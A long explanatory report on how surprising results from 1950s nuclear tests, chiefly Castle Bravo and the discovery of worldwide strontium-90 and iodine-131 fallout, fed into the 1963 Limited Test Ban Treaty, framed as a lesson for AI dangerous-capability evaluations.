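# How surprising nuclear test results led to limits on testing, and whether AI capability tests could do the same

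## What were nuclear tests for, and what counts as a surprising result?

A nuclear test is the explosion of a nuclear device for any purpose other than combat. The United States carried out the first in July 1945, in the New Mexico desert. The Soviet Union followed in 1949 and Britain in 1952. Most early tests took place in the open air, and several of those between 1954 and 1962 had effects their planners had not predicted. In August 1963 the three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground.

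The surprises came before the treaty, but that alone does not show that they led to it. The question also matters now for artificial intelligence. AI developers and some governments run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer systems. An alarming result might or might not lead governments to agree on limits. The nuclear case is an obvious place to look for guidance, provided the history is accurate.

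### Why states tested

Most tests served weapon design. The Nevada Test Organization, the joint agency that ran the American test site in Nevada, published *Background Information on Nevada Nuclear Tests* (1957) as a source book for journalists and officials. It lists nine uses of a full-scale explosion in developing weapons. One was the proof test, in which crews fired a weapon to check it before it entered the stockpile. For the other eight, laboratories usually built a simplified experimental device that would have been of little use in war. They did this to find out whether a theory was adequate, to choose between rival methods of improvement, or to save time by replacing part of a long series of calculations with an explosion. The list also includes exploring phenomena that affected a weapon's performance but that theory could not yet predict with enough certainty, so some tests were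 expected to produce surprises.

Other tests measured what an explosion does to ships, buildings, electronics or people's defences. The Department of Defense usually ran these "effects tests". In July 1946, the United States set off a device 90 feet under water at Bikini Atoll, in the Marshall Islands, to see what it would do to ships moored nearby. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015) officially counts 1,149 American detonations up to 1992, including 890 mainly for weapons development and 100 mainly for effects. Safety experiments, joint tests with Britain and trials of peaceful uses make up most of the rest. The split is rough because many tests had several purposes and the tally records only the main one. Both weapons-development and effects tests produced surprises. Castle Bravo, the 1954 explosion that far exceeded its expected size, was a weapons-development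 test, and Starfish Prime, the 1962 explosion that created an artificial radiation belt, was an effects test.

No official list of test purposes includes showing strength, but governments did read each other's tests that way. In a broadcast of 2 March 1962, which the White House released as *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), President Kennedy said that American security would not have suffered if the Soviet tests of the previous autumn had been only "intimidation & bluff", according to the transcript in Footage Farm's *Presidential Speech* (1962). He argued that they were more than that because over half of them had gone into developing new weapons. Among the American tests he was planning, he ranked effects tests as the most important new type, because they would show how well the country could survive an enemy explosion and respond to it. Since the same explosion provided both the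 display and the technical gain, it is hard to say how much either one motivated any given test.

### Yield, fission and fusion

The yield of an explosion is the energy it releases. The usual units are the kiloton (kt), equal to a thousand tons of the explosive TNT, and the megaton (Mt), equal to a million tons. The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima had a yield of 15 kt.

That bomb was a fission weapon, which releases energy by splitting heavy atomic nuclei, in this case uranium and in others plutonium. A fusion weapon, also called a thermonuclear or hydrogen bomb, gets a large part of its energy from forcing light nuclei together, and it needs a fission explosion to start the process. The largest fission device the United States ever tested, in November 1952, yielded 500 kt. Two weeks earlier, an experimental fusion device called Mike had yielded 10.4 Mt, about twenty times as much. Castle Bravo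 reached 15 Mt, about a thousand times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Larger yields also made prediction errors more dangerous. If designers predict half the actual yield of a 20 kt device, the explosion is 10 kt larger than they planned for. With a 15 Mt device, the same proportional error is 7.5 Mt.

The number of nuclear tests is a poor guide to their consequences because a few very large explosions account for most of the total yield. UNSCEAR, the United Nations committee that assesses radiation exposure, counted 543 atmospheric tests by all countries in *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation* (2000), with a combined yield of 440 Mt. The 25 largest account for nearly two-thirds of that yield. The United States held only six tests in 1954, compared with 77 in 1958, but the yields listed by the Department of Energy for those six add up to about 48 Mt, or 11 per cent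 of the worldwide atmospheric total.

The health risk from a test also depends on how much of its yield comes from fission, which produces the radioactive fragments that matter most for public health, called fission products. UNSCEAR estimates that fission accounted for 189 Mt of the yield of all atmospheric tests, though it had to assume the share for most individual tests, typically a half for those between 0.5 and 5 Mt. The largest test, a Soviet explosion of 50 Mt in 1961, got only 3 per cent of its energy from fission. This was 1.5 Mt, the same amount UNSCEAR would typically assume for a 3 Mt test.

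### Local and worldwide fallout

Fallout is radioactive material that returns to the ground after a nuclear explosion. Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War* defines local fallout as fallout that lands within 24 hours. Worldwide fallout consists of finer particles that rise into the upper troposphere and stratosphere, travel on the wind to every part of the Earth, and come down over months or years, mainly in rain and snow. The 24-hour cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, and UNSCEAR also uses an intermediate class for debris that lands up to several thousand kilometres downwind.

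The height of the explosion does much to determine how the debris divides. When a fireball touches the ground it draws up soil or coral, and radioactive material sticks to particles heavy enough to fall quickly. For an explosion at the surface, UNSCEAR assumes that half of the less volatile debris lands close to the site and another quarter within the wider region. For more volatile substances, including strontium-90, a long-lived fission product that behaves like calcium and collects in bones and teeth, it assumes that half lands in those two zones together and half spreads worldwide. An explosion high enough to count as an airburst sends all its debris into wide circulation. The committee sets the minimum height for an airburst, in metres, at

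55 × *Y*^0.4

where *Y* is the yield in kilotons. For a 20 kt device that is about 180 metres, and for a 15 Mt device it is about 2.6 kilometres. Bravo went off seven feet above the surface.

In all atmospheric tests combined, debris from about 29 Mt of fission fell locally or regionally, and debris from about 160 Mt spread around the world. The global figure is fairly reliable because an independent estimate, based on measurements of strontium-90 on the ground, is about 155 Mt.

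Heavy local fallout tends to come to light quickly because it can make identifiable people ill within days. Worldwide fallout exposes nearly everyone to a small dose, which takes years of sampling to detect. Because it also reached people in countries that had never tested a weapon, it gave those countries a direct stake in whether the testing powers stopped.

### The bodies that recur

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which existed from 1946 to 1974, was responsible for developing and manufacturing the country's nuclear weapons. It conducted nuclear tests with the armed forces and was also the government's main spokesman on their safety. The Nevada source book illustrates this dual role. An information office of the organisation that fired the devices compiled the book, which covers topics from the value of a domestic test site to radiation protection. The responsible agency had already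 cleared all of the material in a security review.

Because of this double role, the AEC was judging its own work when it announced that a result was harmless or within expectations, so its internal papers are usually better evidence than its press releases. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how the AEC denied that atmospheric tests caused any harm to health and attacked its critics, while its own internal studies were raising questions about fallout, above all strontium-90 in food. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the AEC for much of the 1950s, fervently supported testing.

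President Eisenhower also got technical advice from the President's Science Advisory Committee, whose standing rose after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957. In 1958 it worked out arguments about the merits of limiting tests and whether a ban could be verified, while the AEC and senior Pentagon officials wanted testing to continue. The Soviet government under Nikita Khrushchev called for a test ban from the mid-1950s while running a large test programme, and its military also pressed it to keep testing. The British government, led for most of the period by Harold Macmillan, joined the negotiations as the third testing power.

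### Timeline, 1945 to 1963

The Department of Energy records every test in Greenwich Mean Time, so its list dates Bravo to 28 February 1954, although it was already 1 March at Bikini.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July 1945 | The United States explodes the first nuclear device, Trinity (21 kt). |
| August 1949 | The Soviet Union carries out its first test. Washington announces it on 23 September. |
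| October 1952 | Britain carries out its first test. The United States explodes Mike (10.4 Mt). |
| August 1953 | The Soviet Union explodes its first hydrogen device. |
| 1 March 1954 | Castle Bravo yields 15 Mt at Bikini Atoll. |
| May 1955 | Talks that include a test ban begin in a United Nations subcommittee. |
| 31 October 1958 | The United States stops testing on the understanding that the Soviet Union will do the same. Test-ban negotiations open in Geneva. |
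| 1 September 1961 | The Soviet Union resumes testing. The United States follows underground on 15 September. |
| 9 July 1962 | The United States explodes Starfish Prime in space, high above the Pacific. |
| October 1962 | The Cuban missile crisis brings the two powers close to war. |
| 5 August 1963 | The three governments sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which enters into force on 10 October. |

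The United States conducted 77 tests in 1958, none in 1959 or 1960 because of the pause, ten in 1961 and 96 in 1962.

### When a surprise counts as a cause

Laboratories that tested partly to explore what theory could not predict were bound to get unexpected results, and governments changed their testing policies for many reasons. Showing that a surprising result changed a government's policy therefore requires a prediction made before the test, a result outside that prediction, and documents linking the policy decision to the result. If any of these is missing, the claim is at best plausible.

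The prediction has to be made before the test because almost any result looks surprising, or obvious, in hindsight. It also has to be reasonably exact. For Bravo, a State Department account in Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty* gives an expected yield of 8 Mt, while a more common figure is about 6 Mt. The explosion was either nearly double the forecast or two and a half times as large, depending on which figure is used. The predicted range matters as well as the best guess, because a yield of twice the best guess would not surprise designers who had allowed for three times. A single test can also involve several predictions, about the yield, the area of dangerous fallout and the people at risk, and some may be right and others wrong.

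Showing that a test result led to a decision is usually the hardest part, because a decision can follow a test without being caused by it. Eisenhower offered to suspend testing on 22 August 1958, more than four years after Bravo and one day after an international conference of experts had reported on how to detect nuclear tests. Burr and Montford connect the offer to that report. Bravo may still have contributed through public alarm that built up over those years, but that claim needs evidence of the steps in between. The treaty's stated aims include ending radioactive contamination of the environment, which shows how the governments justified the agreement in public. Minutes of private meetings are better evidence of why they wanted it. The sixty-five documents that Burr and Montford collected all come from the US government, so a lack of evidence in them about Soviet motives proves very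 little.

The kind of decision also matters, because a surprise that was enough to make a test director redraw a danger zone could be far from enough to produce a treaty. The smallest decision was to change one test, for example by waiting for a different wind or clearing a larger area of sea. The officials running a test series could make such changes themselves, and in Nevada they routinely postponed tests for weather. A national moratorium, a suspension of testing based on declarations rather than a treaty, needed a decision by the head of government, usually against the wishes of the military and the weapons laboratories. It was not legally binding, and the one that began in 1958 lasted less than three years. A treaty required rival governments to accept the same terms and, in the American case, two-thirds of the Senate to consent, which it did in September 1963 by 80 votes to 19.

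## What went wrong at Castle Bravo, and how did governments react?

Castle Bravo was the first of six explosions in Operation Castle, an American test series held in the Marshall Islands in spring 1954. It tested whether a hydrogen bomb would work with solid fuel. Mike, a fusion device tested in 1952, used liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that has to be constantly refrigerated to stay liquid, and was far too bulky to use as a weapon. The Bravo device weighed about 23,500 pounds, according to the Nuclear Museum, and engineers could readily adapt it for delivery by aircraft.

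A joint task force of the armed services and the AEC ran the series. Major General Percy Clarkson commanded the task force, and Alvin Graves, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, was its scientific director. Crews put the device in a concrete building on an artificial islet at Bikini, with pipes leading to a nearby recording station. They fired it at 6.45 a.m. on 1 March.

*Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), a history written for the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, blames the disaster mostly on the model that planners used to predict fallout. Popular accounts usually blame the size of the explosion or a change in the wind. Kunkle worked at Los Alamos and Ristvet at the agency, and they tend to defend the task force against its critics. However, they base their account on the task force's own records, including several that count against the task force.

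### The yield

Bravo's fuel was lithium deuteride, a solid compound of lithium and deuterium. Deuterium fuses most easily with tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen that is scarce and radioactive. Lithium removes the need to supply much tritium in advance, because neutrons turn it into tritium during the explosion. It comes in two forms, lithium-6 and lithium-7, and the designers were counting on lithium-6, which splits when it absorbs a neutron:

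lithium-6 + neutron → tritium + helium-4 + 4.8 MeV

The tritium then fuses with deuterium:

tritium + deuterium → helium-4 + neutron + 17.6 MeV

The neutron from the fusion carries off 14.1 MeV (million electronvolts, a unit of energy on the scale of single nuclei) and can make more tritium from more lithium.

Natural lithium is less than a tenth lithium-6, and separating the two forms is expensive. By most published accounts Bravo's lithium was about 40 per cent lithium-6 and 60 per cent lithium-7. The designers treated the lithium-7 as nearly inert. They expected it to capture a neutron and become lithium-8, which takes about a second to decay, far too long to affect the explosion. They had discounted what happens when the neutron is fast enough to break the nucleus apart:

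lithium-7 + neutron → tritium + helium-4 + neutron − 2.5 MeV

This reaction absorbs energy, so slow neutrons cannot cause it, but a 14.1 MeV neutron has more than enough. The reaction produces tritium that the designers had left out of their calculations and releases another neutron. The extra tritium led to more fusion. The extra fast neutrons then split more of the uranium around the fuel, which increased both the yield and the fallout.

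Bravo yielded 15 Mt, against the 6 Mt its planners expected, according to *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) by the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified American documents. The archive adds that exactly how the scientists miscalculated was still secret. The standard explanation, however, is that lithium-7 in the fuel unexpectedly added to the yield, and the next test in the series, Romeo, supports it. Romeo used natural lithium, which is mostly lithium-7, and yielded 11 Mt when its designers had expected about 4 Mt.

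The yield was surprising mainly compared with the best estimate. On 18 February, Los Alamos had also sent the task force an upper limit, at the request of its scientific staff. Kunkle and Ristvet report that this limit was high enough to include 15 Mt, and that the designers described it as a yield "which is not expected but should be allowed for in safety considerations". William Ogle, who led the scientific task group, had already told his staff to position aircraft for an even larger explosion, which may have saved the crews.

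### The wind forecast

On 31 March Lewis Strauss, the AEC chairman, told the press that the wind had shifted south of its predicted line and carried fallout over the inhabited atolls. The task force's scientists never took that view. In a memorandum of 12 April, Clarkson and Graves wrote that the wind forecast was off by about 10 degrees at the altitudes that mattered. The error was in the wrong direction but within the normal range for a forecast.

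Some critics have made the more serious charge that the commanders knew the wind was blowing towards Rongelap, an inhabited atoll to the east, and fired anyway. The record of the midnight briefing partly supports this. As a worst case, forecasters assumed a 10-knot westerly wind at 10,000 feet, which would carry fallout towards Rongelap and its neighbour Rongerik. The officers concluded that the fallout would drift too slowly to reach either atoll.

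Kunkle and Ristvet argue that this judgement was correct about the low-level winds. Particles that started at 20,000 feet would move at most 20 miles east before they sank into the trade winds, which blew back towards Bikini. Photographs taken half an hour after the explosion show the lower part of the cloud still over the site. The fallout on the inhabited atolls came from much higher in the cloud.

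### The fallout model

The planners had drawn the wrong conclusion from Mike, an earlier explosion of comparable size at the surface of a similar atoll. Survey teams could account for only about 5 per cent of Mike's debris. The most likely explanation seemed to be that the rest had risen into the stratosphere, which begins at about 60,000 feet in the tropics, and had stayed there while it dispersed and lost most of its radioactivity.

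The planners did not fully trust this theory, so they added safety margins for Bravo, such as counting 12 hours of fallout instead of 6 and including smaller particles than before. But they still modelled the source of the fallout as a column of debris 15 miles across that reached only to the base of the stratosphere. This model put Rongelap Island about 40 miles outside the danger zone.

The fireball drew up some 10 million tons of pulverised coral. The cloud rose past 115,000 feet and spread out until debris was falling from an area about 100 miles across. Some of the grains that landed on Rongelap Atoll were half a millimetre wide, so they fell quickly. Within five hours, potentially lethal fallout was reaching the atoll's uninhabited northern islands, 110 miles from the explosion.

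Analysts disagreed at first about which part of the cloud most of the fallout had come from. An Air Force reconstruction put 80 per cent of the radioactivity in the cloud's stem, while the Naval Radiological Defense Laboratory traced about 90 per cent of the fallout to the head. Both accounts fitted the readings from the islands. Ships sampled the open ocean after Yankee, a 13.5 Mt test in May, and found a broad pattern like the one the naval laboratory had drawn. In 1956 aircraft flew through the clouds of later tests and measured dose rates five to ten times higher in the head than in the stem.

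It is harder to settle whether the planners should have foreseen this. Lieutenant Colonel Lulejian, whose method was the basis for the Air Force reconstruction, later wrote that simply scaling up a small Nevada surface test would have shown Rongelap in the fallout area, and that Bravo would then not have gone ahead. Kunkle and Ristvet answer that the naval laboratory had done such a calculation months earlier, and that it placed the inhabited atolls outside the fallout area.

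The planners' decision to leave people where they were is harder to defend. The head of the Los Alamos health division had warned in 1953 that nobody could be sure fallout from very large explosions would miss inhabited islands. Before the Mike test, the task force had moved the people of the nearest inhabited atoll onto a ship. Planners set out to avoid evacuations for Castle, given their smaller budgets and Mike's apparently harmless result.

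Kunkle and Ristvet conclude that the inhabited atolls would have been contaminated even if Bravo's yield had matched the prediction, but they do not estimate how badly. Their main evidence is Union, a 6.9 Mt test in April, whose cloud was 45 miles wide after ten minutes. They describe Union's cloud as not greatly different from Bravo's, but Bravo's was 75 miles wide at the same age and covered nearly three times the area.

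If fission had supplied the same share of the energy, a 6 Mt explosion would have made 40 per cent as much fission debris as Bravo did. The people on Rongelap Island received about 130 roentgens (R), a measure of gamma radiation, so simple scaling gives a rough dose of 52 R for the smaller explosion. The task force's limit for its own members was 3.9 R. The dose could have been much lower than 52 R, because the naval laboratory's reconstruction puts the inhabited atolls at the very edge of the fallout, and a smaller cloud might largely have missed them.

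### Who was exposed

In the late morning, a pale powder began to fall on Rongelap, whitening people's hair and sticking to their skin. At 2.50 p.m., an automatic detector went off its scale on Rongerik, where 28 American servicemen ran a weather station. Officers on the command ship doubted the reading because the men reporting it had no radiation training and a search aircraft that should have been near Rongerik had found nothing. The officers learned days later that the aircraft had never flown there. On the evening of the test, they ordered a night survey of the atolls, but the order was delayed in the ship's radio room for about 12 hours.

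A radiation officer who reached Rongerik the next morning began evacuating it on his own initiative. A destroyer and a seaplane took the people off Rongelap on 3 March, two days after the explosion, and another destroyer evacuated the people on Utirik on 4 March.

| Group | People | Estimated external dose | Evacuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rongelap Island | 64 | 130 R | 3 March |
| Rongelap fishing party on Ailinginae Atoll | 18 | 80 R | 3 March |
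| US servicemen on Rongerik | 28 | 78 R | 2 March |
| Utirik | 154 | 17 R | 4 March |
| Ailuk | 401 (listed in 1951) | 13 R over a lifetime | None |
| Crew of the *Lucky Dragon* | 23 | 290 R (later estimate) | Reached port 14 March |

These figures cover only radiation from outside the body. The islanders also took in radioactive material with their food and water.

The official totals differ. The usual count is 236 islanders and 28 servicemen, which matches the evacuation figures above. The National Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70* (2024) gives "over 230" people, including the servicemen. Kunkle and Ristvet also refer to about 665 overexposed "island residents". They do not explain that number, but it equals the sum of the 236 islanders, the 28 servicemen and the 401 people on Ailuk.

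The decision not to evacuate Ailuk is the hardest to defend. Commanders left its people there because they expected the dose to cause no illness, although it was more than three times the task force's limit. Two destroyers were available to evacuate them, and Kunkle and Ristvet calculate that leaving on 4 March would have cut the islanders' lifetime exposure to a third.

Over the following weeks, many of the Rongelap people developed skin burns where fallout had stuck to them. Some lost hair, and their blood counts fell. The Utirik people showed no acute symptoms. Kunkle and Ristvet dispute some of the published evidence linking later thyroid disease to fallout, but have no doubt that the Rongelap people, especially the children, suffered medically.

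On 8 March the military set up Project 4.1, a medical study of the people exposed. Some Marshallese later concluded that the exposure had been a deliberate experiment. A planning document dated November 1953 lists the project, but Kunkle and Ristvet trace the entry to an April 1954 amendment that clerks attached to the older document. They found no plans for medical research in the papers from before the test.

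### Secrecy and the *Lucky Dragon*

The AEC at first planned to say nothing about the evacuations unless it had to. Graves objected that the government would look as if it were hiding something from people it was responsible for. The AEC issued a statement on 11 March, but the task force thought it was inadequate.

Three days later a Japanese tuna boat, the *Fukuryu Maru* or *Lucky Dragon*, docked at its home port of Yaizu with 23 sick men aboard. It had been fishing about 85 miles east of the explosion, and fallout had covered its deck. It had been outside the official danger area, by 14 miles according to an American telegram of the time and by about 25 according to Kunkle and Ristvet. The Navy had drawn that boundary to keep out spies rather than to mark where fallout might land.

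The story reached the international press on 16 March, and the American government could no longer control what people learned about the test. Japan had no atomic secrecy laws, so its scientists' findings about the ash soon appeared in newspapers. American specialists offered to help the crew's doctors but, for security reasons, would not tell them what the ash contained. US officials also asked the Japanese government whether the fishermen had communist connections, and it found none.

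People in Japan were also alarmed about their food supply. The boat's catch was radioactive, and the American military responded to the incident by enlarging the danger area from 57,000 to 570,000 square miles, which closed more fishing grounds. In a letter of 30 April to President Eisenhower's wife, Tamaki Uemura of the Japanese YWCA described the damage to the fishing industry and called fish a "must item" in the Japanese diet. By July a cannery on the American west coast had found three radioactive tuna from Japan, and the State Department decided not to tell even its embassy in Tokyo about them.

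The boat's radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died on 23 September. Task force doctors blamed infection and excessive treatment, including dozens of transfusions, while the National Security Archive describes a liver illness that radiation may have made worse. Even by the doctors' account, the test contributed to his death, because the fallout was the reason he was being treated. In January 1955 the United States paid Japan $2 million for losses from Bravo and other tests. The Marshallese victims of the fallout received nothing until the mid-1960s.

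### Calls for a halt, and the American review

Strauss held a press conference on 31 March to reassure the public. When asked how powerful a hydrogen bomb could be, he said one could "take out a city", which drew far more attention than his account of the wind. On 2 April Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, called for a "standstill agreement" on nuclear tests.

The Marshallese petitioned the United Nations on 20 April for an end to the tests or, failing that, for precautions, safety instruction and compensation. The United States administered the islands as a UN trust territory, so the petition raised the question of whether it was meeting its obligations there. The American government called the requests "eminently reasonable" but defended the tests as necessary for peace and security. It also claimed that the islanders had "no medical reason to expect any permanent after-effects".

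The *Chronology of U.S. Study of Nuclear Test Moratorium* (1956), an internal government summary, begins before Bravo, on 5 February 1954, when AEC commissioner Thomas Murray asked Eisenhower to consider a moratorium on large tests. The government moved quickly on the idea only after Bravo. In early April, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles proposed looking into an end to hydrogen bomb tests, and Eisenhower asked Strauss and Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to study it. The timing suggests that Bravo and the protests made the idea more urgent, though the summary does not include Dulles's reasons.

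The military objected on strategic grounds. In *A Proposal for a Moratorium on Future Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1954), dated 30 April, Radford and the other Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that the United States led the Soviet Union in weapons technology by an uncertain margin, and that Moscow could wipe out that lead by breaking an agreement or withdrawing from it. They thought any political benefit would be brief, "whereas the military disadvantages would be far-reaching".

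Bravo strengthened the case for more testing because it had succeeded as a weapons experiment. The Castle series showed that a megaton-class bomb could weigh less than 10,000 pounds, and the task force called the tests vital to national security in its official film.

On 27 May the National Security Council, the president's main forum for defence and foreign policy, discussed a moratorium. It had a Defense Department paper opposing one, and Dulles had by then spent two weeks studying the question with a committee. On 23 June, less than three months after the review began, he too recommended against a moratorium. The council adopted that position, though only "at this time", and asked for work on disarmament policy to continue.

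The United States also rejected later proposals. In October 1954 a British official suggested offering Moscow a moratorium for propaganda purposes, assuming it would refuse, but Dulles turned the idea down. In November he persuaded the French prime minister not to propose a pause at the United Nations. Murray tried again in March 1955. According to a State Department record of that year's debate, Robert Cutler, Eisenhower's national security adviser, worried that a moratorium would endanger "the one great weapon upon which the free world relied". In May Dulles approved the conclusion that the United States should stop testing hydrogen bombs only as part of a comprehensive disarmament agreement with safeguards.

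### What changed

Bravo changed how the United States conducted tests long before it changed testing policy. The task force enlarged the danger area and improvised the ocean surveys that later settled the argument about the cloud. Firing from barges also reduced local fallout, but planners had chosen that method for four of the six tests before the accident.

The AEC did not publish a general statement on the fallout from large explosions until 15 February 1955, almost a year after Bravo. Five days earlier, the National Security Council (1955) had discussed a shortened version, which Dulles welcomed as "more reassuring in tone".

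The United States carried out the remaining five Castle tests by mid-May, and each added measurable fallout on Rongelap, whose people had already left. Yankee, the second largest of the series, was detonated on 4 May, two days before the National Security Council first considered a moratorium. Graves and Ogle canceled an earlier design for Yankee only because Bravo's success had made it obsolete.

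The United States returned to the Marshall Islands for another series of tests in 1956. By then Willard Libby, a chemist who studied the spread of strontium-90, had joined the AEC. He insisted on loading sand onto the firing barges, hoping that more of the debris would fall nearby. According to Kunkle and Ristvet, the sand made no perceptible difference.

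## How did scientists find out what fallout was doing worldwide?

Unlike the local fallout from Castle Bravo, worldwide fallout gave each person a dose so small that no doctor could recognise its effects. To find out whether it did harm, scientists had to measure how much radioactive material was reaching food and people, then estimate the effects of such small doses. They made rapid progress on the measurements between 1953 and 1963, but the effects were still unresolved when the three governments signed the treaty.

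### How fallout reached the body

Strontium-90 worried scientists most. Much of it begins as krypton-90, a gas that decays within minutes into rubidium-90 and then into strontium-90. *Analysis of Stratospheric Strontium-90 Measurements* (Machta and List, 1959) explains that this delay makes the strontium condense later than most of the debris, on particles less than a thousandth of a millimetre across, which hardly fall under their own weight. Explosions below about a megaton leave these particles in the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, where rain removes them in about a month. Larger explosions push most of them into the stratosphere above, where there is no rain and they stay much longer.

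Once the debris has sunk back into the troposphere, rain and snow carry it to the ground. Some lands on grass and crops, and roots take up more from the soil. Cows eat the grass and pass strontium-90 into their milk. When people consume the strontium-90 in food, their bodies deposit it in bone along with calcium. The body retains calcium more readily than strontium, so the ratio of strontium-90 to calcium in new bone is only about a quarter of the ratio in the diet, according to *Estimates and Evaluation of Fallout in the United States* (1963) by the Federal Radiation Council, which advised the president on radiation safety.

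Scientists therefore measured strontium-90 in strontium units. One unit is one picocurie, or about 2.2 radioactive decays a minute, per gram of calcium. Replacing milk with other foods would have been a mistake because it would have raised the ratio of strontium-90 to calcium in the diet. Milk was a main source of strontium-90, but it supplied an even larger share of the calcium.

Iodine-131 acts much faster. Its half-life is eight days, so almost all of it decays within weeks, but it passes from grass to fresh milk in a few days and collects in the thyroid gland of anyone who drinks the milk. An infant's thyroid weighs about two grams, so the same intake gives it roughly ten times the dose an adult's would receive.

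Neutrons from a nuclear explosion strike nitrogen in the air and form carbon-14. Plants absorb it as carbon dioxide, and it then spreads to every living thing. Even a "clean" hydrogen bomb, with little fission, makes carbon-14, because fusion also produces neutrons. The ocean gradually absorbs most of it, but carbon-14 has a half-life of about 5,700 years, so the remainder gives a tiny dose to hundreds of generations.

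### Project Sunshine

In 1953 the AEC began a secret survey, Project Sunshine, to measure how much strontium-90 had already reached people. Laboratories at the University of Chicago, Columbia University and the AEC's New York office analysed soil, animals, dairy products and human bones from about 20 foreign countries. Willard Libby, who ran the Chicago work before he joined the AEC, told a closed meeting in 1955 that anyone good at "body snatching" would be serving the country.

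*In 1950's, U.S. Collected Human Tissue to Monitor Atomic Tests* (1995), a New York Times article, describes documents showing that some sample collectors were told a cover story, that the project was measuring natural radium. Collectors obtained more than 1,500 samples, and the Columbia team analysed 500 of them for a paper in *Science* on 8 February 1957. The worldwide average was about 0.12 strontium units, roughly a ten-thousandth of the maximum level then considered permissible. The team concluded there was no immediate health hazard.

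The bone results filled a gap in what was known and were consistent with what officials had said. In February 1955 the AEC had told the public that strontium-90 would have to increase many thousands of times before anyone noticed an effect. The measurements were also made early, while much of the debris was still in the stratosphere. By 1961 American bone samples averaged 2.6 units, about twenty times the earlier figure, although the two averages cover different populations.

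Until 1959, researchers also did not match the bone samples with samples of what people ate, so they could not easily use the bone samples to predict future levels. Better diet surveys then began. The AEC sampled typical foods in three cities every quarter, and Consumers Union, an independent consumer organisation, collected teenagers' complete diets for two weeks in 24 cities.

### How long debris stayed in the stratosphere

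Libby had proposed in 1953 that the stratosphere stored debris from large explosions. He thought the debris mixed fairly evenly around the world and came down slowly, at about 10 per cent a year. When he became an AEC commissioner in 1954, his view became in effect the official forecast. It was reassuring because it implied that fallout would arrive gradually, spread thinly, and lose its short-lived radioactivity on the way.

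Lester Machta and Robert List, meteorologists at the US Weather Bureau, estimated that about 20 per cent of the debris in the stratosphere left it each year. They argued that air rises into the stratosphere in the tropics, drifts towards the poles and sinks at higher latitudes, so most of the debris should come down outside the tropics, especially in spring. E. A. Martell suggested that debris from Soviet tests, which entered the stratosphere further north, stayed there for only a few months.

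To test these ideas, the AEC sent up balloons carrying air filters from four sites between Minnesota and Brazil. Machta and List, whose research the AEC also paid for, calculated from the samples that the stratosphere held debris from 7.8 Mt of fission in early 1957. Adding up past explosions and allowing for removal at either rate gave 20 to 24 Mt. But the balloons sampled only 16 points in the stratosphere, and nobody knew how efficiently the filters caught such small particles. A different assumption about the filters' efficiency raised the measured total to 12 Mt, still well below the 20 to 24 Mt estimate.

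The dispute became public in March 1959, when Senator Clinton Anderson released a Defense Department letter that put the time for half the debris to come down at about two years. Later sampling gave an even shorter time. Isotopes, Inc., a government contractor, found that several kinds of debris were leaving the stratosphere with a half-time of about ten months between 1963 and 1965. If a constant fraction *k* leaves each year, the share remaining after *t* years is

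*e*^(−*kt*)

At Libby's rate (*k* = 0.1), 82 per cent of the debris would remain aloft after two years. With a half-time of ten months (*k* = 0.83), only 19 per cent would. Libby's rate was clearly too low, although the comparison is not exact, because much of the debris in the 1960s came from Soviet tests in the far north and no single rate applies to all explosions.

Fallout was also less evenly spread than first assumed. The Federal Radiation Council reported that most of it landed in temperate latitudes and that deposits peaked in spring. Milk from the wetter parts of the United States contained about one and a half times as much strontium-90 as milk from the drier parts. Fallout levels in food could be many times higher still in the far north, where lichen collects fallout, caribou eat the lichen, and people eat the caribou.

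In the fallout research, this is the clearest case of measurements contradicting an official prediction. The total amount of strontium-90 was no larger than before, but more of it was landing where most people lived, and sooner.

By contrast, a later official forecast was too high. In 1963 the council found that measured strontium-90 levels were lower than it had predicted a year earlier. Its new forecast was no higher than the old one, even though it now included the large tests of 1962. The council still expected strontium-90 in the American diet to rise from 8–13 units in 1962 to as much as 50 in 1963, and warned that its fallout estimate for that year could be wrong by a factor of two.

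### The baby tooth survey

In 1958, the Committee for Nuclear Information, a group of scientists and residents in St. Louis, began collecting children's milk teeth. A milk tooth takes in calcium before birth and during infancy and then changes little, so a tooth that falls out at seven preserves a record of the strontium-90 the child absorbed years earlier. *Baby Tooth Survey*, the project's booklet, called the teeth then being shed an irreplaceable source of information.

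Louise Reiss, a physician, directed the survey. Volunteers organised "Tooth Roundups" in schools and catalogued tens of thousands of teeth a year, according to the Missouri Encyclopedia. The US Public Health Service paid for a laboratory that opened at Washington University in 1961. Staff there crushed the teeth and measured their radioactivity with a Geiger counter shielded by steel from a First World War battleship.

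Reiss published the first results in *Science* in November 1961, showing strontium-90 rising in the teeth of children born in the early 1950s. The results matched what scientists already knew from milk and bone, so they filled a gap in the record without overturning a prediction. Their main scientific value was to show that a community could monitor its children's exposure without taking samples from the dead.

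The best-known result of the survey is that children born in St. Louis in 1963 had about 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as those born in 1950. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland* reports this figure. It also reports that Eric Reiss, a physician at Washington University, presented the survey's results to the Senate in support of the 1963 treaty. He could not have included that increase, because children born in 1963 did not start losing their baby teeth until about the end of the decade.

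### Iodine-131 in milk

Most scientists did not realise that iodine-131 from fallout was reaching livestock until 1954, when a researcher named Van Middlesworth reported finding it in the thyroids of cattle. He then examined 175 human thyroids from autopsies in Memphis between November 1954 and August 1955 and found 1 to 100 picocuries of iodine-131 per gram, according to *Intake of Iodine 131 by U.S. Population, Fall of 1961*. In 1955 the AEC named iodine-131 as one of the two most hazardous components of fallout, but it also assured Americans that the tests posed little danger.

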